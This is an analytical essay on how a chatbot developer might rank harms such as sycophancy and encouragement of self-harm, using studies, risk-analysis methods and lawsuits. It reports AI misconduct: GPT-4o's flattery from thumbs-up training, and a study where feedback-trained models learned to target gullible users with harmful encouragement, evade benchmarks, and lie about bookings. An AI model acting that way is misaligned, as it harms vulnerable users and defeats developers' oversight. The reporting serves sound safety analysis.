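Part of the cause was a reward signal that the update added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When OpenAI trains a model, it scores the model's responses using several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

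The checks before launch didn't catch the problem. Tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI's process also gave priority to graver harms. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and the company also checked answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. A behavior like A could therefore reach every user without failing a required test. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. After the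 episode, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. A problem that takes so little time and effort to fix should usually be handled early. But ranking it also requires estimates of how many people the update harmed and how badly, and OpenAI's longer account includes neither.

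### How much flattery costs an ordinary user

Experiments give some idea of the harm per person. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common sycophancy was in 11 leading models. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided in every case that they were, but the models affirmed the writer's actions 51 percent of the time on average.

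The researchers then had 800 people in the United States discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. After eight turns, people whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" than the others on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Two experiments on imagined disputes, with another 1,605 people, found larger effects.

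In the live conversations, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it.

These experiments may overstate the damage from flattery, because they compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot. Some of the gap could come from disapproving answers making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as approval. The ratings also recorded what people intended just after one conversation, and they may have apologized the next day anyway.

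In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and followed them for three weeks. Participants with a chatbot were asked to discuss personal matters with it 12 times. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The researchers found no difference between these two groups in time spent with other people or in emotional well-being.

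A fall of 0.19 points is small for one person, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effects of this size can become important across hundreds of millions of users. They also found no sign that the effects were limited to people with weak social ties. However, they chose topics on which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as neglecting sleep. Flattery probably does less harm in a typical conversation, and it may do no such harm in one about a spreadsheet.

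#### When the advice still helps

Users may gain more from a flattering chatbot than they lose. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning.

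The chatbot still moved people away from their initial leanings on average. On questions with a correct answer, it also produced a small improvement in accuracy, 0.12 standard deviations over having no chatbot. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further in the direction they already favored.

This is good evidence against counting every flattering conversation as a loss, but it isn't a reason to take A off the list. A developer who fixes A will still offer a chatbot, so the right comparison is between the same advice with and without the flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot was useful overall, but making it more sycophantic weakened its advice, which then did less to move people away from their initial leanings.

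Flattery may still have some value of its own. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots, 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, often because it seemed to understand them best. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants enjoyed the extra-sycophantic version less than the standard one. Both results make sense if people like roughly the amount of agreement that current chatbots provide and dislike much less or much more.

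A developer could subtract that enjoyment from A's harm, but some of the harm falls on people who never used the chatbot. If a user decides not to apologize to his sister because the chatbot told him he was right, she bears some of the harm and gets none of the enjoyment.

### Many people at small risk

Flattery looks mild in these experiments, but a few thousand participants are too few to reveal a grave harm that happens once in 100,000 cases. Such rare harms can matter more than they seem to. In *Sick individuals and sick populations*, the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose (1985) concluded that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In one of his examples, women under 30 had the lowest individual risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of these mothers that they had half of all the affected babies. Women of 40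 and over, whose individual risk was much higher, had only 13 percent.

The same could be true of the chat service. Suppose each case of misleading flattery adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a death, perhaps by encouraging someone to stop taking a medicine:

1,000,000 cases a week × 1/100,000 = 10 deaths a week

Behavior C, encouraging self-harm, contributes to five deaths. Behavior A, flattery, contributes to ten, so it would now come first even for someone who thinks that no amount of flattery can outweigh a life. The two behaviors would tie if the risk of flattery contributing to a death were one in 200,000.

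This also changes A's severity weight. If a death has a weight of 100,000, a one-in-100,000 chance of death has a weight of 1, which is all the weight the example gives a case of flattery. Either A's ordinary effects have almost no weight, or A's total weight should be higher than 1.

Rose used his finding to compare two ways of preventing disease. Doctors can find and treat the people at highest risk, or society can lower everyone's risk a little. He calculated that lowering a whole population's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would correspond to about a 30 percent fall in deaths attributable to blood pressure. Similarly, a chatbot's developer could detect users in crisis and handle their conversations differently, or train the model to flatter everyone less.

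Screening directs effort to the people who need it most, but Rose warned that it predicts individual illness poorly. Most people with risk factors stay well for years, while others fall ill just after a doctor has given them the all-clear. Screening also has to continue indefinitely, because there are always new people at risk. Rose thought the causes that affect everyone should come first, although he said the two approaches don't usually compete.

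His argument doesn't prove that A is dangerous. A small exposure may carry no risk, or nearly all the risk may fall on a few vulnerable users, in which case protecting them would achieve most of the benefit.

#### Why the risk is hard to prove

A developer will struggle to find out whether flattery's risk is one in 100,000, one in ten million or zero. Suppose 100 of the million people A flatters each week would die that week anyway, and flattery raises the number to 110. If the developer removes the flattery for a random half of them, it should expect about 50 deaths a week in that half and 55 in the other. Chance alone will often produce a difference that large.

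The developer would need to run this experiment for about 33 weeks to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. In that time, flattery would kill about 165 people in the group that still received it. The developer would also have to find out what happened to users after they closed the app, which most companies cannot do.

C is easier to prove, because a transcript can show the chatbot encouraging self-harm. A developer that waits for proof will work on C and leave A alone, even if A kills twice as many people. The developer could instead estimate A's risk without an exact figure, since it only needs to judge whether the risk is likely to be above or below one in 200,000. Shrader-Frechette favored this sort of reasoning for imperceptible harms, arguing that probabilistic risk assessment handles them better than Parfit's approach does.

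An estimate can also be badly wrong, and people who already dislike flattery may convince themselves that a high one is right. If the team's plausible range runs from one in ten million to one in 50,000, A could cause between one death every ten weeks and 20 a week. A range that wide is a reason to investigate A, but a weak reason to delay work on preventing the five deaths that C is known to cause.

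### Whether mild failures warn of grave ones

Mild failures might also deserve attention as a warning of serious ones. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, argued in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers took this ratio to mean that a factory could prevent serious injuries by reducing everyday slips and near misses. An AI developer who accepted this would expect work on A to reduce C as well.

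Fixing the causes of mild accidents prevents serious ones only if they share those causes. A loose stair rail may cause many bruises and one broken neck, and repairing it prevents both. But a count of minor injuries doesn't measure the risk of an explosion. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board later criticized the company for relying on a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. The safety engineer Fred Manuele, a critic of H. W. Heinrich's work on accident prevention, argued that many serious injuries happen during non-routine work and near sources of high energy.

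The Claude study offers a partial test for chatbots. Sharma and colleagues took their conversations from December 2025 and used an AI classifier to grade each one's potential for distortion. For beliefs, a mild case might be a failure to correct a mistaken statistic, and a severe one might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot. Anthropic published approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Mild cases per severe case |
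|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 22 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | 30 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 128 |

In every row, cases become rarer as severity rises, but that alone doesn't show that mild and severe cases share a cause. For beliefs, they probably do. The most common mechanism in moderate and severe cases was sycophantic validation, such as telling users that their theories about being followed were "CONFIRMED." A less sycophantic model should confirm fewer delusions. For actions, the most common mechanism was Claude writing complete scripts, such as messages to a partner, which users appeared to send unchanged. A model could still write such scripts without flattering anyone.

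Anthropic's figures over time also count against a simple link between sycophancy and distortion. The company says that sycophantic behavior has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Still, a team using sycophancy as its warning signal would have expected the potential for distortion to fall.

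#### What a "mild" label can hide

Suppose the invented service, which handles 100 million conversations a week, distorted beliefs at the same rates as Claude, and its developer listed this as a single behavior. The entry would include about 1.7 million mild cases a week, 400,000 moderate ones and 77,000 severe ones. Because most would be mild, someone might well label the whole entry mild.

However, with 22 mild cases for every severe one, the severe cases do more total harm if each is more than 22 times as bad as a mild one. Confirming a paranoid delusion is surely more than 22 times as bad as leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected. The entry would deserve a high place on the list, but mainly because of its less common cases, and a developer who started with the most common ones would spend its time on mild failures such as uncorrected statistics.

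The severity ratings measure only the potential for harm, so not every severe case involved actual harm. About one conversation in 2,100 showed signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief, and about one in 5,600 showed signs of a distorted action. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

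The boundary between mild and moderate is also uncertain. When the researchers checked their classifier against human ratings, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human's, but a moderate case rated mild would count as within one level. If a tenth of the 1.7 million mild cases were moderate, the number of moderate cases would rise by about 40 percent. A developer could find an error that large by having people read 500 randomly chosen conversations labeled mild, but that sample would almost certainly not include a death that happens once in 100,000 cases.

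## Whether averages hide grave harm to vulnerable users

A behavior that looks mild on average can still ruin a few lives. A developer who ranks behaviors by frequency times average severity may miss this, because many small harms can add up to the same total as one grave harm. A team may also set the severity weight by imagining a typical user, even when most of the harm falls on people in crisis. Estimates of how often a very rare harm occurs may be little better than guesses.

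Defenders of expected harm answer all these objections by saying that a correct sum already includes the worst cases, so if grave harms are missing, someone must have used the wrong numbers. This is true as arithmetic, but the right numbers can be very hard to get.

### What a single total leaves out

Suppose one behavior causes one unit of harm to each of 10,000 users, and another causes 10,000 units of harm to a single user. Both have an expected harm of 10,000 units, so they rank equally.

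Kaplan and Garrick, consultants who had worked on the risks of nuclear power, objected to this kind of result in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They disliked the common saying that risk is probability *times* consequence and preferred "probability *and* consequence," because multiplication equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, which are "clearly not the same thing at all."

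On their definition, a risk is the full answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The answers form a table with one row for each scenario. From the table, an analyst can draw a risk curve, which shows the chance of a loss of *at least* each size, much as a frequency-number curve does for deaths. For a single conversation with the invented chat service, three points on the curve are:

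| Size of loss | Chance per conversation |
|---|---|
| At least 1 unit | About 1 in 100 |
| At least 1,000 units | About 1 in 950,000 |
| At least 100,000 units | 1 in 20 million |

The average of this curve is 0.016 units, the loss a new user can expect. Kaplan and Garrick held that the risk is the curve and not its average. If the curves of two products cross because one causes more small harms and the other more large ones, neither is simply riskier. An analyst can reduce each curve to one number by assigning a value to every size of loss and averaging, but Kaplan and Garrick warned that this discards a great deal of information.

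A defender of expected harm can reply that two risks may differ and still be equally bad. On this view, someone who thinks one user's loss of 10,000 units is worse than 10,000 losses of one unit should give that user's loss a higher weight. Raising it to 20,000 would rank the behavior that causes the single large loss first. This reply works against anyone who accepts that harms add up, but not against someone who thinks the worst-off person has a special claim that no total can express.

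But the lost information also matters because the two behaviors call for different responses. A developer would probably retrain the model to stop the common mild harm. For the rare grave harm, the developer might also need to recognize the person in danger and find them human help. Keeping the table beside the total preserves this information and takes almost no extra work.

### Scores for the worst cases

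Financial firms have a similar problem, since an average return doesn't show how large the worst losses are. One measure they use is conditional value at risk, which is the average loss across a specified worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%.

For the chat service, the worst one in a million conversations are 100 conversations a week. If we look only at behavior C, encouraging self-harm, five of those 100 cost 100,000 units each and the other 95 cost nothing. The average is 5,000 units. The same calculation for all three behaviors gives:

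| Behavior | Average over all conversations | Worst 1 in 100 | Worst 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (misleading flattery) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| B (wrong medical advice) | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| C (encouraging self-harm) | 0.005 | 0.5 | 5,000 |

Ranking by the worst 1 in 100 conversations gives the same order as the plain average, with A first. Ranking by the worst 1 in a million puts C first and A last. A and C change places when the share falls below 1 in 200, and nothing about the service makes one share more correct than another. A developer who uses this measure still has to make a value judgment, because the choice of share affects the order much as the weight given to a death did before.

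The measure also requires the developer to know how A's harm is distributed. The table assumes that every flattered user loses one unit. If 100 of them quit a job or stop taking a medicine and lose 5,000 units each, A's score for the worst one in a million is 5,000, the same as C's.

To compute a worst-group score, the developer groups users rather than outcomes, averages the harm within each group, and judges the model by the group with the highest average. Suppose 100,000 of the week's 100 million conversations are with people in crisis, and the developer can replace its current model with a more cautious one that is slightly less useful to everyone else.

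| Model | Average loss, people in crisis | Average loss, everyone else | Average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Cautious | 1 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The cautious model has a better worst-group score than the current model but a worse overall average. People in crisis account for a thousandth of conversations, so reducing harm to them by four units per conversation lowers the overall average by only 0.004. If the weights are right, switching to the cautious model adds about 200,000 units of harm a week, so someone who ranks by expected harm would call the switch a mistake.

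Worst-group scores depend heavily on how the developer groups users. If it groups them by country, each country's average can hide harm to the much smaller number of people in crisis. If it keeps making the groups smaller, it ends up with a group of five people who died, which amounts to putting the gravest harm first. The score also gives no weight to anyone outside the worst group, so a tiny gain for people in crisis could justify a large loss to everyone else. It seems more useful for detecting problems than for ranking them, and someone should investigate when it differs from the overall average.

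### When the typical user isn't the one at risk

The expected-harm formula has to average severity over cases of harm rather than over users, because the two averages differ if vulnerable people encounter a behavior more often than others do.

Suppose a chatbot confirms a false belief in 1 in 100 ordinary conversations, and each case does one unit of harm. Suppose it also confirms a false belief in 1 in 5 conversations with people in crisis, and each of those cases does 100 units of harm because the belief may be a delusion.

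- Everyone else: 99.9 million × 1/100 × 1 = 999,000 units
- People in crisis: 100,000 × 1/5 × 100 = 2,000,000 units

The true total is about 3 million units of harm a week. People in crisis account for only 2 percent of the cases but suffer two-thirds of the harm. A team that averaged severity over all users would get about 1.1 units. Multiplying that by 1,019,000 cases would give a total of 1.1 million, which misses more than 60 percent of the harm.

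Defenders of ranking by expected harm are right that the inputs are at fault here. But the team can correct them only if it measures harm to vulnerable users separately, and an overall average doesn't show that it needs to.

#### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many of ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The company's chief executive had put the number of weekly users at 800 million earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, so the percentages convert to people as follows:

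| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would overcount them. If the shares stayed the same as ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users, the first row would now be 840,000 people and the others 1.8 million each.

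The 560,000 figure is an estimate of how many people show signs of a mental health emergency, whatever they came to the chatbot to talk about, but Windows Central described them as people turning to it for mental health help. The figure also doesn't measure how many people the chatbot harmed.

Users who may be experiencing psychosis or mania are easy to miss in a sample. Only about one message in 10,000 showed possible signs of either, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random messages would most likely find none.

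OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty. On more than 1,000 such conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated grader rated 91 percent of the updated GPT-5's answers as fully compliant with the company's guidelines, compared with 77 percent for the earlier version. For other mental health emergencies, the figure rose from 27 to 92 percent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the newer tests around cases its models were not yet handling ideally.

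Such tests are good for comparing models on the conversations that matter most, but they can't show how often models give harmful answers. The test conversations are much harder than ordinary ones, and an answer can fall short of the guidelines without hurting anybody. Multiplying the 9 percent failure rate by 1.2 million people to get 108,000 bad answers a week would therefore produce a meaningless number.

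#### Models that learn whom to mislead

Training can cause a model to give vulnerable users worse answers than it gives others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user tells a chatbot therapist about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice. A minority, whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to act on the urge.

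Even when gullible users were only 2 percent of all users, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even without being told that these users were gullible.

The model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, so these tests did not detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, with mixed results. In a setting where the chatbot had learned to claim falsely that it had booked a ticket, the filter stopped the lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

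The experiments involved no real people, used settings where the researchers expected trouble, and tested small models of at most 27 billion parameters. They show that an ordinary training signal can produce this pattern without anyone intending it, but not that any commercial chatbot treats vulnerable users this way. OpenAI also trained the GPT-4o update partly on thumbs-up ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered so many people. A model that flattered only one user in 50 this way would have attracted much less attention.

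A developer could catch the 2 percent case by reading 100 conversations at random, because about two would involve vulnerable users. If the vulnerable group were as small as the 0.07 percent who show signs of psychosis or mania, the developer would have to read about 1,400 conversations to find one.

### What the lawsuits allege

Several families say this kind of harm has already happened. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Fortune (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how severe Adam's conversations had become, but that the chatbot didn't end them because the company put engagement before his safety.

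OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused a teenager's death by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said in its answer to the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

Both accounts come from parties to the case, and a court may accept neither in full. But the dispute shows how an average could mislead even within one person's history. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 good referrals and five dangerous replies. A grader that scores each reply separately will rate 95 percent of them safe. The developer needs to know whether the five did harm that the 100 didn't prevent. For a behavior like C, it should therefore grade the whole history as well as each reply.

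OpenAI's other point matters for counting deaths, because expected harm should include only deaths that would not have happened without the chatbot's behavior. A person at high risk might have died anyway, and even a complete transcript may not show whether they would have. But the same person may also be the most likely to die because of a dangerous reply. A developer that dismissed every case with earlier warning signs would leave the people in most danger out of its figures.

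The Raines' case is now one of many. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a court order on whether to coordinate the California suits, lists it among them. In August 2026 a judge approved the lawyers who will lead the coordinated litigation for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, a judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling didn't decide whether ChatGPT played a part in the deaths. On December 1, 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* still described the families as learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

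The attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight suits mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The alleged harms range from encouraging suicide, violence and delusions to giving poor tax advice. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. If they are right, flattery and the graver harms are less separate than A and C are in the example.

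Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight state suits from October share the same lawyers and contain long identical passages, so the nine states' suits amount to fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence. The number of private suits doesn't show how often chatbots contribute to deaths, because a family can sue only if it finds the conversations, suspects a link and gets a lawyer, and some families that sue may be mistaken about the cause. The suits are most useful to developers as individual cases to study, since a single transcript can reveal a type of failure that nobody had listed.

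### Rates too rare to measure

Suppose the chat service's reviewers read 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no case of C. That sounds reassuring, but it's compatible with a frightening number of cases. If the true rate is p per conversation, the chance of finding none in n independent conversations is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The highest rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of finding none satisfies e^(−pn) = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives pn ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300,000 conversations, the limit is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, that would be 1,000 cases a week, 200 times the figure in the example.

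To bring the limit down to the example's rate of 1 in 20 million, reviewers would have to read 60 million conversations, or 60 percent of a week's traffic, and find no cases. They would also have to recognize every case. If they miss half of them, the limit from the smaller review doubles to 1 in 50,000.

They can get a limit 100 times lower, with a tenth of the reading, by sampling only conversations with people in crisis. If all cases of C occur among the 100,000 such conversations each week, then reading 30,000 of them and finding none limits the rate to 1 in 10,000, or 10 cases a week. The limit fails if the filter that selects these conversations misses some people in crisis.

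The rule of three gives only an upper limit, but a developer needs an estimate to rank behaviors. Kaplan and Garrick suggest how to make one when no cases have been seen. Critics of nuclear safety studies had complained that no list of accidents could include those nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a row for "other" scenarios and using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to take into account that none had happened yet.

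The same method works for C. Suppose that before the review, the team thinks C's rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 20 million. At the higher rate, the chance of finding nothing in 300,000 conversations is about 5 percent. At the lower rate it is 98.5 percent. After the review, the probability of the higher rate is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.985) ≈ 4.8 percent

The team is now fairly sure that C happens five times a week. But a 4.8 percent chance of 1,000 cases adds about 48 to the expected number, bringing it to about 53. With a weight of 100,000 for each death, C's expected harm is 5.3 million units, more than five times A's. A team that used only the more likely rate would get 500,000 units for C and rank A first.

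This supports the defenders of expected harm. The formula handles uncertainty properly as long as the team enters the average over all the rates it considers possible, rather than its single best guess.

#### Forecasting from small tests

Before release, a developer has no user conversations to sample and must rely on tests, which are usually much smaller than the use that follows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to use small tests to predict how a model will behave in that wider use. A model's answers to the same question vary, so a question that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. The paper calls that chance the question's elicitation probability. Researchers can estimate it by asking the question many times. For one particular wording of the answer, they can calculate it directly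 from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and these grow in a predictable way as the number of questions increases. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 questions have a probability of at least 1 in 10⁶, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it should fall by another third with each further tenfold increase:

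| Most dangerous share of questions | Exponent | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

A developer with 1,000 test questions might never see a harmful answer, but could still predict that the worst of 100,000 questions would produce a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts. The developer would do this by fitting a line to the ten most dangerous test questions and extending it.

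The researchers tested this method on questions designed to make Anthropic's Claude models give instructions for producing dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across their tests of the worst question, the method's forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to believe that a risky model is safe.

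Being accurate to within a factor of ten is excellent for such a forecast, but too coarse to rank A and C, whose expected harms differ by a factor of two. Jones and colleagues also tested only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, and they assumed that people would ask the same kinds of question after release as in the test. That assumption is doubtful for C, because a person in crisis may get a dangerous reply after weeks of conversation that no test question resembles.

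Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) presented a newer method for measuring rare answers with less computation in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed how much a single attempt can miss by putting 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when they gave one answer to each request, each complying with 1.6 percent of them. After 10,000 answers to each request, Llama had complied at least once with 74 percent of the requests and Qwen with 64 percent.

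Generating 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues instead altered a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collected harmful answers from that version, and corrected for how much more likely it was than the original to give them. For example, if the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, the original's rate is 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of sampling the original model directly while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

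They also found that harmless-looking changes to a question's wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. A developer therefore can't test one wording and assume that the result holds for the many others real users will choose. Both methods estimate how often a model produces an output, not how often the output leads to harm.

### What a focus on the tail costs

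When a team concentrates on rare grave harms, the ranking can depend on its guesses. The estimate of 53 cases a week started from the assumption that two rates were equally likely, which no data supported. If the team had started by giving the higher rate a 1 percent chance, the same review would have produced an estimate of 5.5 cases a week. Two careful teams could therefore read the same 300,000 conversations and disagree by about a factor of ten. With the lower estimate, C's expected harm would be 550,000 units instead of 5.3 million, and A would come first.

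Conditional value at risk, the average harm across a chosen worst fraction of conversations, doesn't avoid this difficulty. If that fraction is one in a million, a sample of 300,000 conversations will probably contain none of the worst ones, so the developer would have to guess most of the score.

Ranking by the highest rate that the evidence allows is worse still, because it moves the least studied behavior to the top. Suppose a newly listed behavior E is as severe as C, and reviewers have checked only 3,000 conversations for it and found nothing. By the rule of three, E could occur in up to 1 in 1,000 conversations, or 100,000 times a week. It would rank far above C only because reviewers had checked so few conversations. The sensible response is to read more conversations before assigning engineers to fix E, since a few days of reading could lower that upper limit a hundredfold.

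Measures against rare harms also affect people who were never in danger. OpenAI points out that catching most unsafe conversations means tolerating some false alarms. Suppose the chat service's detector recognizes 99 percent of conversations with people in crisis and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Each week it flags 99,000 people in crisis and 999,000 who aren't. If the service then ends each flagged conversation and shows a helpline number, about ten of every eleven people it cuts off were not in crisis.

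If each false alarm does half a unit of harm, together they do about 500,000 units a week. That equals the expected harm of all five deaths, so under the example's weights the measure would break even only if it prevented every death. Someone who gives a death more weight will accept the harm from false alarms more readily, but should still want to know how large it is.

Cutting off the conversation may also fail the people it is meant to protect. Some of them have nobody else to talk to at that moment, and not all will call the helpline. If being cut off led to one extra death for every 20,000 people in crisis, the measure would cause about five deaths a week, as many as it could prevent. No one knows the real rate, which is a reason to test the measure on a small scale first.

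Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable or unacceptable in isolation. A rational person compares the costs and benefits of the available options, and rejects a risk if the same benefit is available with less risk. The chat service has options besides ending the conversation. OpenAI has trained its model to stay supportive while pointing people toward friends, family or professional care, and it moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. If such a switch harms a wrongly flagged user by only a hundredth of a unit, the false alarms do about 10,000 units of harm a week, and preventing one death every ten weeks would be enough to justify them.

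## Whether irreversibility should multiply a harm's rank

A developer can't undo a user's death the way it can refund lost money. Many people think this difference should raise a harm's rank beyond what its severity and frequency already contribute. The UN's Principle 24 gives priority to harms that a delay would make impossible to remedy, and the EU's AI Act also mentions how reversible an outcome is. In the invented chat service, behavior A (misleading flattery) has twice the expected harm of behavior C (encouraging self-harm), but some people would still fix C first because the deaths it causes can't be undone.

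### Permanent harms and growing harms

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and the word covers several problems. Sometimes nobody can undo a harm, but money or other help can make up for it. A harm can also get worse for the same victim while the developer decides how to respond.

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | Can money make up for it? | Does it grow while the victim waits? |
|---|---|---|---|
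| Death | No | Not for the person who died | No |
| Leaked private images | Rarely, once strangers have copies | Partly | Yes, as copies spread |
| Lost money | Usually, with a refund | Yes | Sometimes, through debt or a lost home |
| False belief | Often, with a correction | Only for some of its results | Yes, if the victim acts on it |

Whether a harm is still growing matters most when deciding which problem to handle first. Suppose one bug has leaked a user's private photos and another has overcharged a different user. The leak has done 10 units of harm so far and will do another 10 each day until someone gets the photos taken down. The overcharge has done 50 units, and a refund any time this month would put it right. A team that can handle only one problem a day should start with the photos, even though the overcharge has done more harm so far, because delaying the refund by a day would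 do almost no further harm.

A death, by contrast, is complete when it happens, so a quick fix can't help that victim. C is urgent because about five more people will die next week, and its frequency already includes those deaths. Calling C "irreversible and therefore urgent" confuses the permanence of each death with the need to prevent more.

A false belief can cause permanent harm once someone acts on it. A user who wrongly thinks her business plan is sound loses little if someone corrects her before she quits her job, but a correction after she quits comes too late to get the job back. Some of A's harm is therefore permanent too, even though flattery seems reversible.

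### Multiplier, threshold or tie-breaker

A multiplier is the most direct way to give irreversibility extra weight. A's expected harm is 1,000,000 units a week and C's is 500,000, so multiplying C's harm by more than 2 puts C first. Raising the weight of a death above 200,000 would also put C first. A heavier weight can produce any ranking the multiplier can, and the multiplier splits one value judgment into two numbers that different people may set without consulting each other.

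The team also has to apply the multiplier consistently. Suppose it is 3, and a quarter of the flattery cases leave behind something permanent, such as a resignation or a broken friendship. If those cases are as bad as the others on average, A's total rises to 750,000 + 750,000 = 1,500,000, the same as C's. If half of A's cases are permanent, no multiplier can put C first. The method seems to favor C mainly because a death is obviously permanent and nobody has checked what happened to the flattered users.

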